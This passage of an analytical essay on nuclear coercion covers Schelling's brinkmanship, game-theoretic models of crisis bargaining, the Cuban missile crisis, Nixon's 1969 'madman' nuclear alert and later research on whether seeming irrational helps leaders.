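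Sometimes the coercer has to start running the risk before the target can respond. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver has no other way to make his threat convincing, so he must accept some danger even if the hitchhiker obeys at once. Suppose that the coercer in the numerical game must run some risk of war before the target can comply, and that a refusal brings a further risk of the same size. The coercer then has no useful threat, because it would accept an initial risk of at most 3.8 per cent, even if it were sure that the target would comply, and the target would not move for a further risk of less than 4 per cent. If the initial risk were only half as large as the further one, the coercer could threaten a further risk of up to 7.7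 per cent, so a threat between 4 and 7.7 per cent could work.

A lottery reduces the coercer's expected loss from carrying out a threat, but does not by itself make the threat credible. After a refusal, the coercer still has to choose between running a 5 per cent risk of war, with an expected loss of 5, and backing down, with no loss. In this part of his argument, Schelling assumed that the coercer had bound itself to the lottery beforehand. The lottery's advantage is that it requires a much weaker commitment. A penalty of just over 5 for backing down would be enough, whereas a threat of certain war would need a penalty of more than 100.

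### Risk that neither side controls

Schelling thought that a coercer would usually fail if it avoided commitment by announcing that it might or might not retaliate, as it saw fit, because the target would expect it to choose peace when the time came. The uncertainty has to come from something outside the coercer's control. A radar may give a false alarm, a local commander may exceed his orders, or each government may misread what the other is preparing to do. The coercer decides only whether to enter a situation in which such things can happen.

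Schelling compared the two sides to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But one of them can walk out onto loose gravel, where he might slip despite his best efforts, and the other may give in to make him come back. Schelling therefore described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, where nobody knows exactly how great the danger is. If the brink were a sharp edge, a sure-footed climber could stand there safely and decide whether to jump, and his companion would have little reason to fear that he would.

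Schelling imagined the purest form of this threat as a small box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel would spin once a day, with a known probability of setting off total war, and the box's owner could not stop it until the adversary had met his demands. The adversary would not have to wonder whether the owner had the nerve to start a war. But the owner would want the probability to be low, because he too would face the risk until the adversary had time to comply.

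Schelling thought limited war was one of the cruder ways for governments to create such a risk. An ordinary tripwire either sets off a general war or fails. He came to see the Western forces in Europe as a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the danger of general war would grow as an invader crossed one after another. On this view, the forces could deter an attack even if they were likely to lose. If deterrence failed, the West could still respond without making general war certain. If it had threatened a one-in-twenty chance of general war, it would have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it.

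President Kennedy reasoned in a similar way during the Berlin crisis. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), by the political scientists Pauly and McDermott, quotes his October 1961 letter to NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad. Kennedy wrote that the nuclear deterrent would not be credible to Soviet leaders unless they saw that NATO was ready to fight at a lower level, and so understood the risk of escalation. He acknowledged that the allies would only partly control the timing and scale of nuclear use.

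The argument does not require reckless leaders. Schelling pointed out that even an orderly government cannot say in advance exactly how it will respond to every crisis. The decision may depend on who is in the room, whether a particular study is ready, or what an officer with delegated authority thinks the president would want. Secrecy also limits how far a government can prepare. A government can be unpredictable without deceiving its adversary about its intentions, because it cannot fully predict its own behaviour.

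### Brinkmanship as a contest

The target can usually wait as well, or raise the risk itself. Suppose that a confrontation carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster each week. If the target expects the coercer to hold out for five weeks, it faces a total risk of 4.9 per cent and does better to concede at once. If it expects the coercer to give up after three weeks, the total risk is just under 3 per cent, and it does better to wait. The weeks it has already survived should not affect its decision, because only the remaining risk matters.

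On the simplest account, the side with the higher critical risk wins. If both sides in the numerical game knew each other's critical risk, the target could take a step carrying a 3.9 per cent risk, which it would accept to win but the coercer would not. The coercer would foresee this and not make its demand. But this account cannot explain why states come near the brink, since the side with the lower critical risk would always give way at the start. They may do so because neither knows how much risk the other will bear.

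Robert Powell, a political scientist, built this uncertainty into his models. His *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) used it to give the ideas of resolve and critical risk a firmer basis in game theory. "MAD" stands for mutually assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. His *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) analysed a crisis in which each state is unsure of the other's resolve. The states bargain in sequence, and a state that escalates instead of giving way prolongs a contest that may end in disaster. Powell solved for sequential equilibria, in which each state makes its best choice at every stage given its beliefs, which it revises as it watches the other.

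Powell found that the more resolved state may lose. Beliefs about the opponent can produce this result. Suppose that the coercer's next step carries a 5 per cent risk of a disaster in which the target would lose 100, and that the target keeps the prize if it stands firm and survives. One target values the prize at 4 but sees only a 10 per cent chance that the coercer will back down before taking the step. Its expected loss from disaster if it stands firm is 4.5, so it concedes. Another target values the prize at only 3 but sees a 50 per cent chance that the coercer will back down. Its expected loss is 2.5, so it stands firm.

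Powell also found that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable. In the example, suppose the true chance of the coercer backing down is 50 per cent. If the first target learns this, it too will stand firm, creating a 2.5 per cent risk of disaster. Had it remained mistaken, it would have given in and avoided that risk.

### Whether faster escalation is more dangerous

A faster increase in risk may not make disaster more likely, because each side may respond by giving up sooner. Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, used the phrase "the neutrality of escalation", and a continuous version of the numerical game shows how such neutrality can arise.

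Suppose that the confrontation carries a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster each day and that both sides can leave at any time. In one equilibrium, neither can predict when the other will quit. For the coercer to be willing either to stay or to leave, its chance of winning 4 on a given day must balance the 0.1 per cent risk of losing 100, so the target must concede with a probability of 2.5 per cent a day. For the target, the chance of saving 4 must balance the same risk of a disaster that would leave it 96 worse off, so the coercer must back down with a probability of 2.4 per cent a day. The contest lasts about 20 days on average. The target concedes 50 per cent of the time, the coercer backs down 48 per cent of the time and disaster occurs 2 per cent of the time.

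If the daily risk doubles, both sides must quit twice as fast to keep the balance. The contest then lasts about 10 days, but the total risk of disaster is still 2 per cent. If each side would lose 200 in a disaster instead of 100, the risk falls to 1 per cent, so each side's average loss from disaster stays at 2. On average, the coercer does no better than if it had never made the demand, and the target does no better than if it had conceded at once.

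This neutrality depends on the strong assumptions that both sides know how fast the risk is growing and can leave as soon as they wish. If an offer takes a day to reach the other capital, a faster crisis is more dangerous because more risk builds up during that day. The game also has other equilibria, including one in which the target expects the coercer never to leave and therefore concedes immediately, with no risk.

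The example also shows that resolve can be a handicap. If the coercer now values the prize at 8, and the target knows it, the coercer will stay for a smaller daily chance of winning. In the new equilibrium the target concedes half as fast, and the coercer wins only a third of the time. If the target does not know, it keeps conceding at the old rate. The coercer then does best to stay to the end, and wins 96 per cent of the time. The other 4 per cent of cases end in disaster. The first result depends on a delicate equilibrium that real governments may never reach, and it would be rash to conclude that a state should care less about what it wants.

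Schram and Kenkel's later paper, *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, gives some support to the ordinary view of resolve, finding that more resolved actors broadly take greater risks and do better. This may be compatible with Powell's findings, because the effect of a state's resolve depends on whether an adversary knows about it and can adjust to it. But it is a reason not to treat Powell's reversals as the normal case.

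Military strength plays almost no part in these contests, although it seems to matter to real decision-makers. In a later model by Powell, a challenger can use more force, but doing so raises the risk of nuclear war. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) finds that the risk of accidental escalation may raise or lower the amount a state needs to spend on conventional forces for deterrence. The risk makes war worse for the challenger, so the defender may be able to deter an attack with a smaller army. But it also makes war worse for the defender, which can make its willingness to fight less credible.

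### The Cuban missile crisis

The confrontation over Cuba in October 1962 is the most famous case of nuclear brinkmanship. Slantchev's model explains why Soviet ships turned back at the American blockade, but not why the Soviets removed the missiles already on the island. Shared risk may explain the removal. The longer the blockade lasted, the more likely it became that someone would fire without orders from either leader, and Khrushchev could end that danger by withdrawing the missiles.

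Pauly and McDermott describe several incidents that fit this explanation. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures required them. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. American radars, hastily turned to face south, gave false warnings of incoming missiles. Military routines created dangers that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev intended. On the usual account, Khrushchev gave way because he was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the growing risk.

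This account is hard to test with a single crisis. In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev won concessions from Kennedy, who promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the crisis as a dynamic game of Chicken with brinkmanship on both sides, which fits these concessions better than an account in which Kennedy threatened and Khrushchev only responded. A shared fear of disaster could explain why both leaders sought a bargain, but not by itself why the bargain favoured Kennedy.

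The United States also had stronger conventional forces near Cuba and a larger nuclear arsenal. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that states with superior arsenals can run greater risks because they could limit the damage to themselves. In the numerical game, if the coercer's loss from disaster were 50 instead of 100, its critical risk would rise from 3.8 to 7.4 per cent, well above the target's. Pauly and McDermott respond that a climber who draws a knife to cut the rope may find it too blunt, or may frighten his companion into acting first. Kennedy could not be sure of destroying every Soviet weapon, but even incomplete superiority could affect how much risk each side would accept. The outcome therefore does not show whether the advantage lay in resolve or in arms.

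The incidents are better evidence that leaders can lose control of their forces than that they can lose control of the decision for war. After Soviet forces shot down the U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy could still choose whether to attack in reply. He decided not to, though a different president might have decided otherwise.

### Who makes the final choice

Unless launch is automatic, someone almost always still has to choose to start a nuclear war after an accident or false alarm. If war is worse than backing down at every stage, a rational leader will never choose it. Powell used this point against the theory in a 1985 article, arguing that the threat depends on a particular irrational act and that if nobody finds this act plausible, nothing has been left to chance.

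Pauly and McDermott accept that a person usually keeps the final choice, but argue that the risk remains. A leader who could avoid war may choose it out of anger or panic, or because he has misread the situation, and neither side can rule this out. They replace the image of a single fall from a cliff with a series of ledges. A climber who slips to a lower ledge may be hurt, but can still decide whether to climb back or go further down.

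Counting near misses is not enough to estimate the risk of war, because the risk also depends on how leaders would respond to one. Suppose that a confrontation has a 20 per cent chance of producing a serious accident. If war always followed, the risk would be far above the target's critical risk of 4 per cent. If leaders would respond with nuclear war in only 5 per cent of such cases, the risk from accidents would be 1 per cent, and the target should hold out. The threat would work only if leaders would respond this way in at least 20 per cent of cases.

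Pauly and McDermott draw on psychology to explain why this second probability is not zero. Angry people tend to play down risks and overestimate their chances of victory, whereas frightened people become more cautious. A desire for revenge can make retaliation attractive even when it brings no material gain. During the 1973 Middle East war, Henry Kissinger warned Moscow not to send troops, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, replied that his leaders had "become so angry, they want troops". Whether or not this was true, it gave Kissinger reason to think he might not be able to predict Moscow's actions by calculating Soviet interests.

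Leaders also tend to overestimate their control over events and to see an adversary as more unified than it is, so they mistake its accidents for deliberate acts. A pilot's mistake can then look like the start of an attack. These misjudgments can make war more likely even if both leaders are calm and neither wants it.

Someone other than the person making the threat may also make the final choice. In 1757 the French general Louis-Joseph de Montcalm warned the British defenders of Fort William Henry that once his guns opened fire, he might be unable to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered in return for safe passage. Some of the allies felt that the agreement had robbed them of their plunder and attacked the departing column. Pauly and McDermott use the case to show how a commander can try to exploit his lack of control. The danger was real,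 but the warning did not bring a quick surrender, and Montcalm could not keep his promise of safe passage.

Schelling's account already included some of this. He listed panic, madness and mischief among the causes of inadvertent war, along with mechanical failure, and he assumed that people make the imperfect government decisions he described. His theory needs a risk that the coercer cannot reduce to zero, and an unpredictable human decision can create that risk just as well as a roulette wheel can. Powell's objection is decisive only if the target is almost certain that everyone with access to the weapons will behave rationally. With a critical risk of 4 per cent, even modest doubt may be enough.

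But human choice makes the risk harder to manipulate. A coercer can order its aircraft to fly dangerously close to the adversary's, which Schelling regarded as an especially pure example of this kind of threat, but it cannot easily control the chance that the adversary's president will use nuclear weapons in response to a collision. Pauly and McDermott therefore recommend measures that restrain decision-makers, such as requiring two people to approve every step, longer procedures for checking orders and direct lines of communication between adversaries. These measures would make war less likely but also weaken the threat for any government that wanted to rely on it.

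### Doubts about inadvertent war

The historian Marc Trachtenberg questioned whether great wars begin inadvertently. A roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) opens with an account of his argument. Trachtenberg held that the idea rests to an extraordinary degree on one reading of July 1914, in which mobilisation plans overwhelmed the statesmen, and he found little basis for that reading. In his view, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chose to give up control rather than losing it, and let events take their course after weeks of exhausting diplomacy. Trachtenberg also feared that talk of impersonal forces would let politicians escape responsibility for their decisions, when the prospect of bearing that responsibility helps to restrain them.

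If he is right, the First World War, the best-known example of a war that nobody chose, was in fact chosen. His interpretation is contested, and other scholars have debated it with him in print. A defender of Schelling can also accept much of it, because what matters to a government at the start of a crisis is whether the crisis could end in a war that nobody then intends. A chancellor who gives up on peace after weeks of strain is an example of that danger, even if he acts deliberately. But his choice would also have depended on what he wanted and what he expected from a war. Since a nuclear war offers far less hope of victory than Bethmann Hollweg may have seen in 1914, the example is weak evidence about how a leader would choose now.

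Joshua Rovner, a contributor to the roundtable by Hymans and colleagues, doubts that such threats achieve much, even if the danger is real. If leaders exaggerate an adversary's competence and unity, they will be slow to believe that it might have an accident. A government that resorts to vague threats may also reveal that it lacks the resolve to make clear ones. Rovner finds few cases in which a target understood such a threat and gave way. He also notes that leaders who were aggressive with conventional weapons have become cautious when they considered nuclear ones. President Eisenhower grew anxious for other options during the first Taiwan Strait crisis, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reportedly went pale when he saw estimates of what a nuclear war in Europe would do.

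Marika Landau-Wells, another contributor to the roundtable, stresses that coercion depends on what the target believes, not on how dangerous the situation is. A government may run a serious risk and gain nothing if the other side has not noticed the risk or has confidence in the people in charge. A target may also give in to a danger that hardly exists. Pauly and McDermott reply that psychology may strengthen or weaken brinkmanship, and that its net effect is still unclear.

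The war in Ukraine has not settled the matter. After its invasion in 2022, Russia made veiled nuclear threats to keep NATO out of the fighting. Janice Gross Stein, also writing in the roundtable, argued in 2023 that this was not a fair test of Schelling's strategy, because Russia had neither put its strategic nuclear forces on alert nor taken tactical nuclear weapons out of storage, and so had not given up any control. Washington had also decided before the invasion not to send its own forces, which makes it hard to credit the later threats with keeping them out. Washington then supplied Ukraine with increasingly powerful weapons in small steps, watching how Russia reacted to each. Stein warned that the success of one step is weak evidence that the next will succeed, because Russian leaders may not know their own limits until someone crosses them.

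The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not show that brinkmanship is safe. Schelling remarked that someone who survives one round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is harmless. Pauly and McDermott count about twenty nuclear crises. If each had carried an independent 5 per cent risk of war, the chance of getting through all twenty without war would still have been 36 per cent. If each had carried a 14 per cent risk, the chance would have been about 5 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against very high risks, but it does not distinguish a 1 per cent risk, which the target in the numerical game should ignore, from a 5 per cent risk, to which it should yield.

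## Appearing irrational as a bargaining tactic

If leaders might start a war out of anger or panic, a calm leader may gain by seeming angry. Niccolò Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it is sometimes wise to pretend to be mad. The idea attracted new interest in the nuclear age because it seemed to make implausible threats credible without changing the weapons or the stakes. A coercer who would lose by carrying out a threat can convince a target only if the target thinks he is mad.

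But "mad" can mean several things. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described rationality as a collection of attributes, so people can depart from it in many ways. They may have inconsistent values, calculate badly, fail to receive messages or let chance influence their decisions. He wrote that Hitler, the French parliament and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor might all suffer from irrationality, but of different kinds. Some kinds help a party that makes threats, and others help a party that resists them.

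### Unusual preferences

A coercer that enjoys revenge may prefer to punish a refusal rather than back down. Its threat is then a warning, and a target that knows the coercer's preferences has good reason to believe it. Game theorists would not call this coercer irrational, since it acts on its preferences, though most people would call a leader mad if he valued revenge above the lives of his own citizens.

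Unusual preferences can also protect a target. If the target in the threat game minds the punishment only half as much as expected, its critical risk doubles from 40 to 80 per cent.

Schelling took his best-known example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. The police know that a chemist supplies explosives to anarchists in London, but they do not arrest him because he carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps his hand on a rubber ball that would set it off when squeezed. When a companion asks why the police believe he would blow himself up, the chemist answers that the device alone would not protect him, and that he is safe because of what the police think of his character. He has not bound himself to carry out the threat, since he would still have to choose to squeeze the ball. Schelling remarked that the chemist may be a fanatic, a faker or a shrewd diplomat, and that it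 makes no difference as long as the police believe him.

Schelling had also heard of patients in mental hospitals who sometimes get their way by threatening to cut their veins or set their clothes on fire. Most of the harm would fall on the patient, but an attendant may still prefer to grant a small request. The patients' indifference to injury also makes them hard to discipline, so it helps them both make threats and resist them. Schelling left open whether they were very crazy or very wise.

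### Poor self-control and deafness to threats

A person with poor self-control may carry out a threat despite knowing that doing so is foolish. Suppose the coercer in the threat game has a 10 per cent chance of losing its temper after a refusal and would otherwise back down. The target should refuse, because that chance is below its critical risk of 40 per cent. But if the punishment were a war in which the target would lose 100, its critical risk would be only 4 per cent, and it should comply. A bad temper is therefore most useful to a coercer with a very destructive weapon.

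Poor self-control can help a target by discouraging threats, because the target may break the rules even when it wants to obey them. Suppose a coercer has committed itself to war if the target disobeys, and would lose 100 in that war. It gains on average only if the chance of disobedience is below about 3.8 per cent. A coercer that knows the chance is higher has a reason not to make the threat, but one that does not know may make it, and then both sides suffer.

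A target that cannot hear or understand a threat has a similar advantage. Schelling's example was Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister who nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951. Mossadegh wore pyjamas and reportedly wept, and when British and American diplomats explained what would happen to his country if he remained obstinate, they were apparently unsure whether he understood them. Schelling compared this to telling a puppy that you will beat it to death if it wets the floor. But failing to understand protects a target only against threats, and in August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped organise a coup that removed Mossadegh.

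A target can also make himself unable to comply. Schelling suggested that someone facing extortion might drug himself, or break the hand he uses to sign cheques. Institutions can achieve the same effect. A secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they cannot prove how they voted, and an old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates.

Deafness is less useful to a coercer. Being unable to hear pleas and counter-threats may help, but a coercer that could not tell whether the target had complied would be as likely to punish compliance as refusal, so the target would have no reason to comply.

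### Pretending to be mad

A sane coercer may imitate any of these traits. Suppose that 100 leaders all appear mad. Five are truly mad and would punish a refusal, while the other 95 would back down. If targets cannot tell them apart, they put the chance of punishment at 5 per cent. This is far too low to make a target comply in the original threat game, but it exceeds the 4 per cent critical risk in the nuclear version, so targets there comply with all 100 leaders.

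If appearing mad works, more sane leaders will try it. If the number of sane leaders who do so doubles to 190, only 2.6 per cent of those who seem mad really are, and targets should refuse. Pretence therefore works best when it is rare or difficult, and when the threatened harm is so great that even a slight suspicion of madness is enough to make the target concede. In a formal model by Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo, a crazy player makes unreasonable demands and always chooses the most aggressive option. The model likewise implies that a rational leader can sometimes gain by pretending to be crazy.

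### Ellsberg, Kahn and Schelling's reservation

Ellsberg gave one of his Boston lectures, "The Political Uses of Madness", on this subject on 26 March 1959. In the 2019 article *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus credits him with the first and most complete statement of the theory. Ellsberg argued that a blackmailer who threatens a war that would be very costly to both sides is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad". One way is to be so unpredictable that the victim thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything". Another is to be consistent but have payoffs that the victim would not expect. Such a blackmailer might care nothing about the costs of war, or refuse anything short of total victory.

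A 1 per cent chance of punishment would not coerce the target in the original threat game, but it would be more than enough to coerce one that stood to lose 1,000 in a war. A blackmailer with extreme preferences can also coerce targets that would tolerate much more risk, because they may be nearly certain that he will act. Ellsberg thought that Hitler had relied on unpredictability when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and on his unusual preferences when he demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, in 1938. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant the lecture as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice to American leaders.

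Kahn called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality" and illustrated them in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. According to The New York Review of Books, he defined escalation as a "competition in risk-taking", much like Chicken. In his example, a skilful driver gets into the car drunk and throws whisky bottles out of the window so that everyone can see his condition. He wears very dark glasses, and once the car is moving fast he throws out the steering wheel. Kahn noted that the driver has a problem if his opponent is not watching or has done the same.

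These tricks work in different ways. A drunk driver can still swerve but is less likely to. A driver in dark glasses cannot see his opponent throw out his steering wheel, so the opponent gains nothing by doing it. A driver who throws out his own wheel has committed himself, so he does not need to seem mad.

Schelling did not want American deterrence to depend on displays of impulsiveness. He argued that a government that has to appear responsible cannot seem impetuous forever about its most important decisions. Becoming fanatical would also be a serious drawback, even if it made threats convincing. He thought the American government was rich and mature enough to arrange a series of believable responses that did not depend on guesses about a president's temper.

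Schelling argued that a responsible government may be unable to seem irrational whenever it wants to, but that it also cannot guarantee its own moderation. His example was President Kennedy's speech of 22 October 1962, in which Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western hemisphere with a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Carrying out the threat would probably have contradicted the policy of controlled and flexible responses that Kennedy's defence secretary had set out less than six months earlier, yet Schelling did not find the threat entirely incredible.

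### Nixon's theory

The phrase "madman theory" comes from Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, during the Vietnam War. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled him saying, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob." Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He predicted that their leader, Ho Chi Minh, would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

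Nixon probably did not get the idea of appearing irrational from the strategists. The historian Jeffrey Kimball, writing for History News Network, finds that they analysed and criticised the strategy in the late 1950s but did not recommend it. Kimball emphasises what Nixon learned as Eisenhower's vice president and Nixon's admiration for Khrushchev, whose reputation for rashness, Nixon said, "scared the hell out of people".

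Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning to China had helped to end the Korean War in 1953. Burr and Kimball (2015) report that he repeated this to President Johnson twelve years later, saying he had sent the warning through the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. A State Department official looked for evidence and found no record of such a specific threat. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in his notes that he had told Nehru only that the United States would probably make a stronger military effort if the armistice talks failed. Burr and Kimball think that such warnings, even if they reached Beijing, were probably not critical to the Chinese decision. Nixon may therefore have based his theory on a success that had little to do with nuclear threats.

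In the spring of 1969 Nixon and Kissinger, then his national security adviser, had the navy practise laying mines, hoping that Hanoi would expect a blockade of its ports. When this failed, Nixon asked a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, to warn Hanoi that he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force" unless the peace talks produced a solution by 1 November. White House planners prepared a campaign of mining and bombing. A September paper included nuclear strikes on three passes between North Vietnam and Laos and on two railway lines to China.

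Nixon cancelled the attack in October because he was worried about how it would look alongside the large antiwar demonstrations due that month and the next. Melvin Laird, his defence secretary, had also warned that a related military plan might mean losing more than 100 aircraft in five days without decisive results. Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert instead.

### The alert of October 1969

The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. The air force stopped training flights so that more bombers could stand ready, and the navy sent more missile submarines to sea. American warships manoeuvred in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean, the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan, and followed Soviet merchant ships bound for North Vietnam. From 27 October, nuclear-armed B-52 bombers flew patrols over eastern Alaska. Kissinger told Haldeman that he had "signal-type activity" going on around the world to jar the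 Soviet Union and North Vietnam, according to a diary entry reproduced in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002).

The White House wanted Soviet intelligence to notice these measures without becoming alarmed, and it wanted to keep them hidden from the public. Even the commanders did not know the measures' purpose. A week after the alert ended, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that he could not judge its success because he did not know its objectives.

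Moscow noticed at least part of the alert. Wheeler reported that the Soviet navy had seen the American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and American intelligence recorded that Soviet ships in the Red Sea had reversed course on 21 October. But the CIA found no sign of acute Soviet concern, and no reflection of the alert in Soviet or Chinese diplomacy or news media. Burr and Kimball found no mention of it in the memoirs of Soviet officials. Much of the American intelligence about Soviet reactions remains secret.

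On 17 October Ambassador Dobrynin asked to see Nixon, and Kissinger told Haldeman that this might be a big break on Vietnam. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that when Dobrynin met Nixon on 20 October, he proposed a date for arms control talks and read out a note from the Soviet leadership. In it, they described American hints about "alternate" methods of ending the war as a rather open threat, and warned that using force in Vietnam would be extremely dangerous. The note did not mention the alert. Nixon lectured Dobrynin for half an hour. According to Burr and Kimball, the alert changed neither Moscow's policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position at the peace talks. The deadline of 1 November passed without an attack, and Nixon turned to gradually withdrawing American troops while strengthening the South Vietnamese army.

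Historians disagree about the purpose of the alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not explain it definitively. Nixon may have wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. The two countries were in a border conflict, and there was intelligence that Soviet leaders were considering an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities. But according to a planning document of 9 October, the United States should appear ready for any eventuality "on or about 1 November", the deadline set for Hanoi. That document and Haldeman's diary make it more likely that the main purpose concerned Vietnam.

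If so, the plan depended on five steps. Soviet officials had to notice the alert, connect it with Vietnam, believe that Nixon might lose control, and decide to put pressure on Hanoi. Hanoi then had to give way. Even if each step had a 70 per cent chance of success, the plan would have worked only about one time in six.

Officials also tried to avoid real danger. They decided against extra reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union because of the risk of an incident, and cut back a nuclear exercise in case Soviet listeners mistook its messages for real orders. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) found that commanders resisted or ignored some of Nixon's orders and carried out others more vigorously in ways that suited their own organisations. The operation visible to Soviet observers was therefore partly the commanders' work, and only loosely reflected what Nixon wanted to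 convey.

There is little sign that the alert convinced Soviet leaders that Nixon was truly mad, so it cannot show how they would have reacted if they had believed this. The spoken threats are a better test, because the Soviet note shows that Moscow had heard them and understood them as threats. They still did not produce the help Nixon wanted.

### Why madness weakens promises

A threat succeeds only if the target believes that the coercer will leave it alone once it concedes. A reputation for madness can undermine that belief.

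Let *p* be the probability that the coercer punishes a refusal and *g* the probability that it attacks even after a concession. In the threat game, refusing costs the target 10*p* on average. Conceding costs it 4, plus 10*g* for the chance of an attack. The target does better to concede only if

*p* − *g* > 0.4.

A leader who is dangerous only when provoked might punish a refusal with probability *p* = 0.5 and a concession with probability *g* = 0, so the target should concede. A leader with wild mood swings might have *p* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.3. He is more dangerous, but *p* − *g* is only 0.3, so the target should refuse. Madness helps him only if it makes punishment sufficiently more likely after a refusal than after a concession.

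A target also has reason to resist a coercer who is never satisfied. Suppose he is certain to punish a refusal and never attacks after a concession, but the target expects three demands, each worth 4. The target would lose 12 by conceding every time. If a fight would end the demands, the target should refuse the first one and lose 10 instead.

McManus builds her account of madness on this distinction. She separates leaders who seem to calculate rationally but have extreme preferences from those who seem not to weigh consequences at all. She then asks whether others expect the madness in all situations or only over particular issues or provocations. The table shows her prediction for each type and the case she used to illustrate it.

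| | Extreme preferences | Failure to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited to certain issues or provocations** | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland | Potentially helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin |
| **General** | Harmful: Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration | Harmful: Muammar al-Qaddafi against the Reagan administration |

McManus expects extreme preferences about a single issue to help most, because they can make the target almost certain of punishment, whereas a bad temper lets the target hope to escape it. In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called Hitler "half mad", but after meeting him told the cabinet that he showed "no signs of insanity". McManus argues that British officials thought Hitler had extreme preferences, and that their belief, or hope, that these were confined to uniting Germans was crucial to their decision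 to give way. That belief was no longer plausible after Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, and Britain promised to support Poland.

The cases make the theory plausible but test it only weakly. McManus acknowledges that other factors affected the outcomes. Saddam and Qaddafi, the leaders she classes as generally mad, ruled much weaker states than the United States, while Hitler and Khrushchev led great powers, so differences in strength could explain much of the pattern. Khrushchev also never forced the Western powers out of Berlin.

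### Larger tests

McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, carried out the first large statistical test of how a leader's reputation for madness affects general deterrence (discouraging other states from starting disputes) and bargaining success once a crisis has begun. She used news reports to measure which leaders had this reputation. It harmed general deterrence. In crises it was sometimes harmful too, though it could help under certain conditions. Her analysis suggested that the harm arose because leaders with this reputation had difficulty making believable promises.

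Using reputations was sensible because a target responds to what it believes about a leader. But reporters may be quicker to call a leader mad when his country is already in conflict with others, so some of the association could come from conflict producing the reputation. *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the abstract of a talk at CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai, describes surveys and survey experiments on the same question. It reports that perceived madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace less so, especially when the reputation is very strong.

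Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) is more favourable to the theory. Its five survey experiments indicated that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but also does the leader significant political harm at home, which may make the strategy less effective. Nixon's experience suggests how this could happen. The prospect of mass protests was helping to restrain him at a time when he wanted Hanoi to believe that nobody could.

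These findings conflict less than they seem to. In an experiment, researchers can tell respondents that a leader is mad and measure how they react to a single dispute. A real leader must first convince his adversaries that he is mad, and then face the consequences of that reputation in later disputes. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded in a 2017 book that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership had all failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their nuclear threats. Psychologists have found that anger and emotional inconsistency can win concessions in negotiations, but their participants did not have to decide whether to arm against the other party for years to come.

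### Trump's unpredictability

Donald Trump has openly embraced the tactic. "We need unpredictability," he told the *New York Times* in 2016. In 2019 he noted that people had called his approach to North Korea crazy and said it had brought the country to the bargaining table. North Korea did negotiate, but kept its nuclear weapons.

In his second term, Trump has used tariffs as his main threat, often announcing, raising and suspending them within days. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* accepts that this approach could have a strategic logic, but argues that it will probably fail because of a crucial flaw.

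Some governments have given way. In January 2025 Colombia turned back two American military aircraft carrying deported migrants. Trump threatened a 25 per cent tariff that would rise to 50 per cent, and Colombia agreed the same day to accept the flights. In June 2025 the NATO allies set a target of spending 5 per cent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035, after Trump had suggested for years that he might not defend members that spent too little.

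It is hard to say how much of this was due to unpredictability. Colombia depended heavily on the American market, and a tariff on its goods would have cost the United States little, so the threat would have been credible even from a calm president. The allies already had reason to fear Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. But doubt about whether the United States would defend them can only have made that fear worse, so Trump's unpredictability may well have mattered there.

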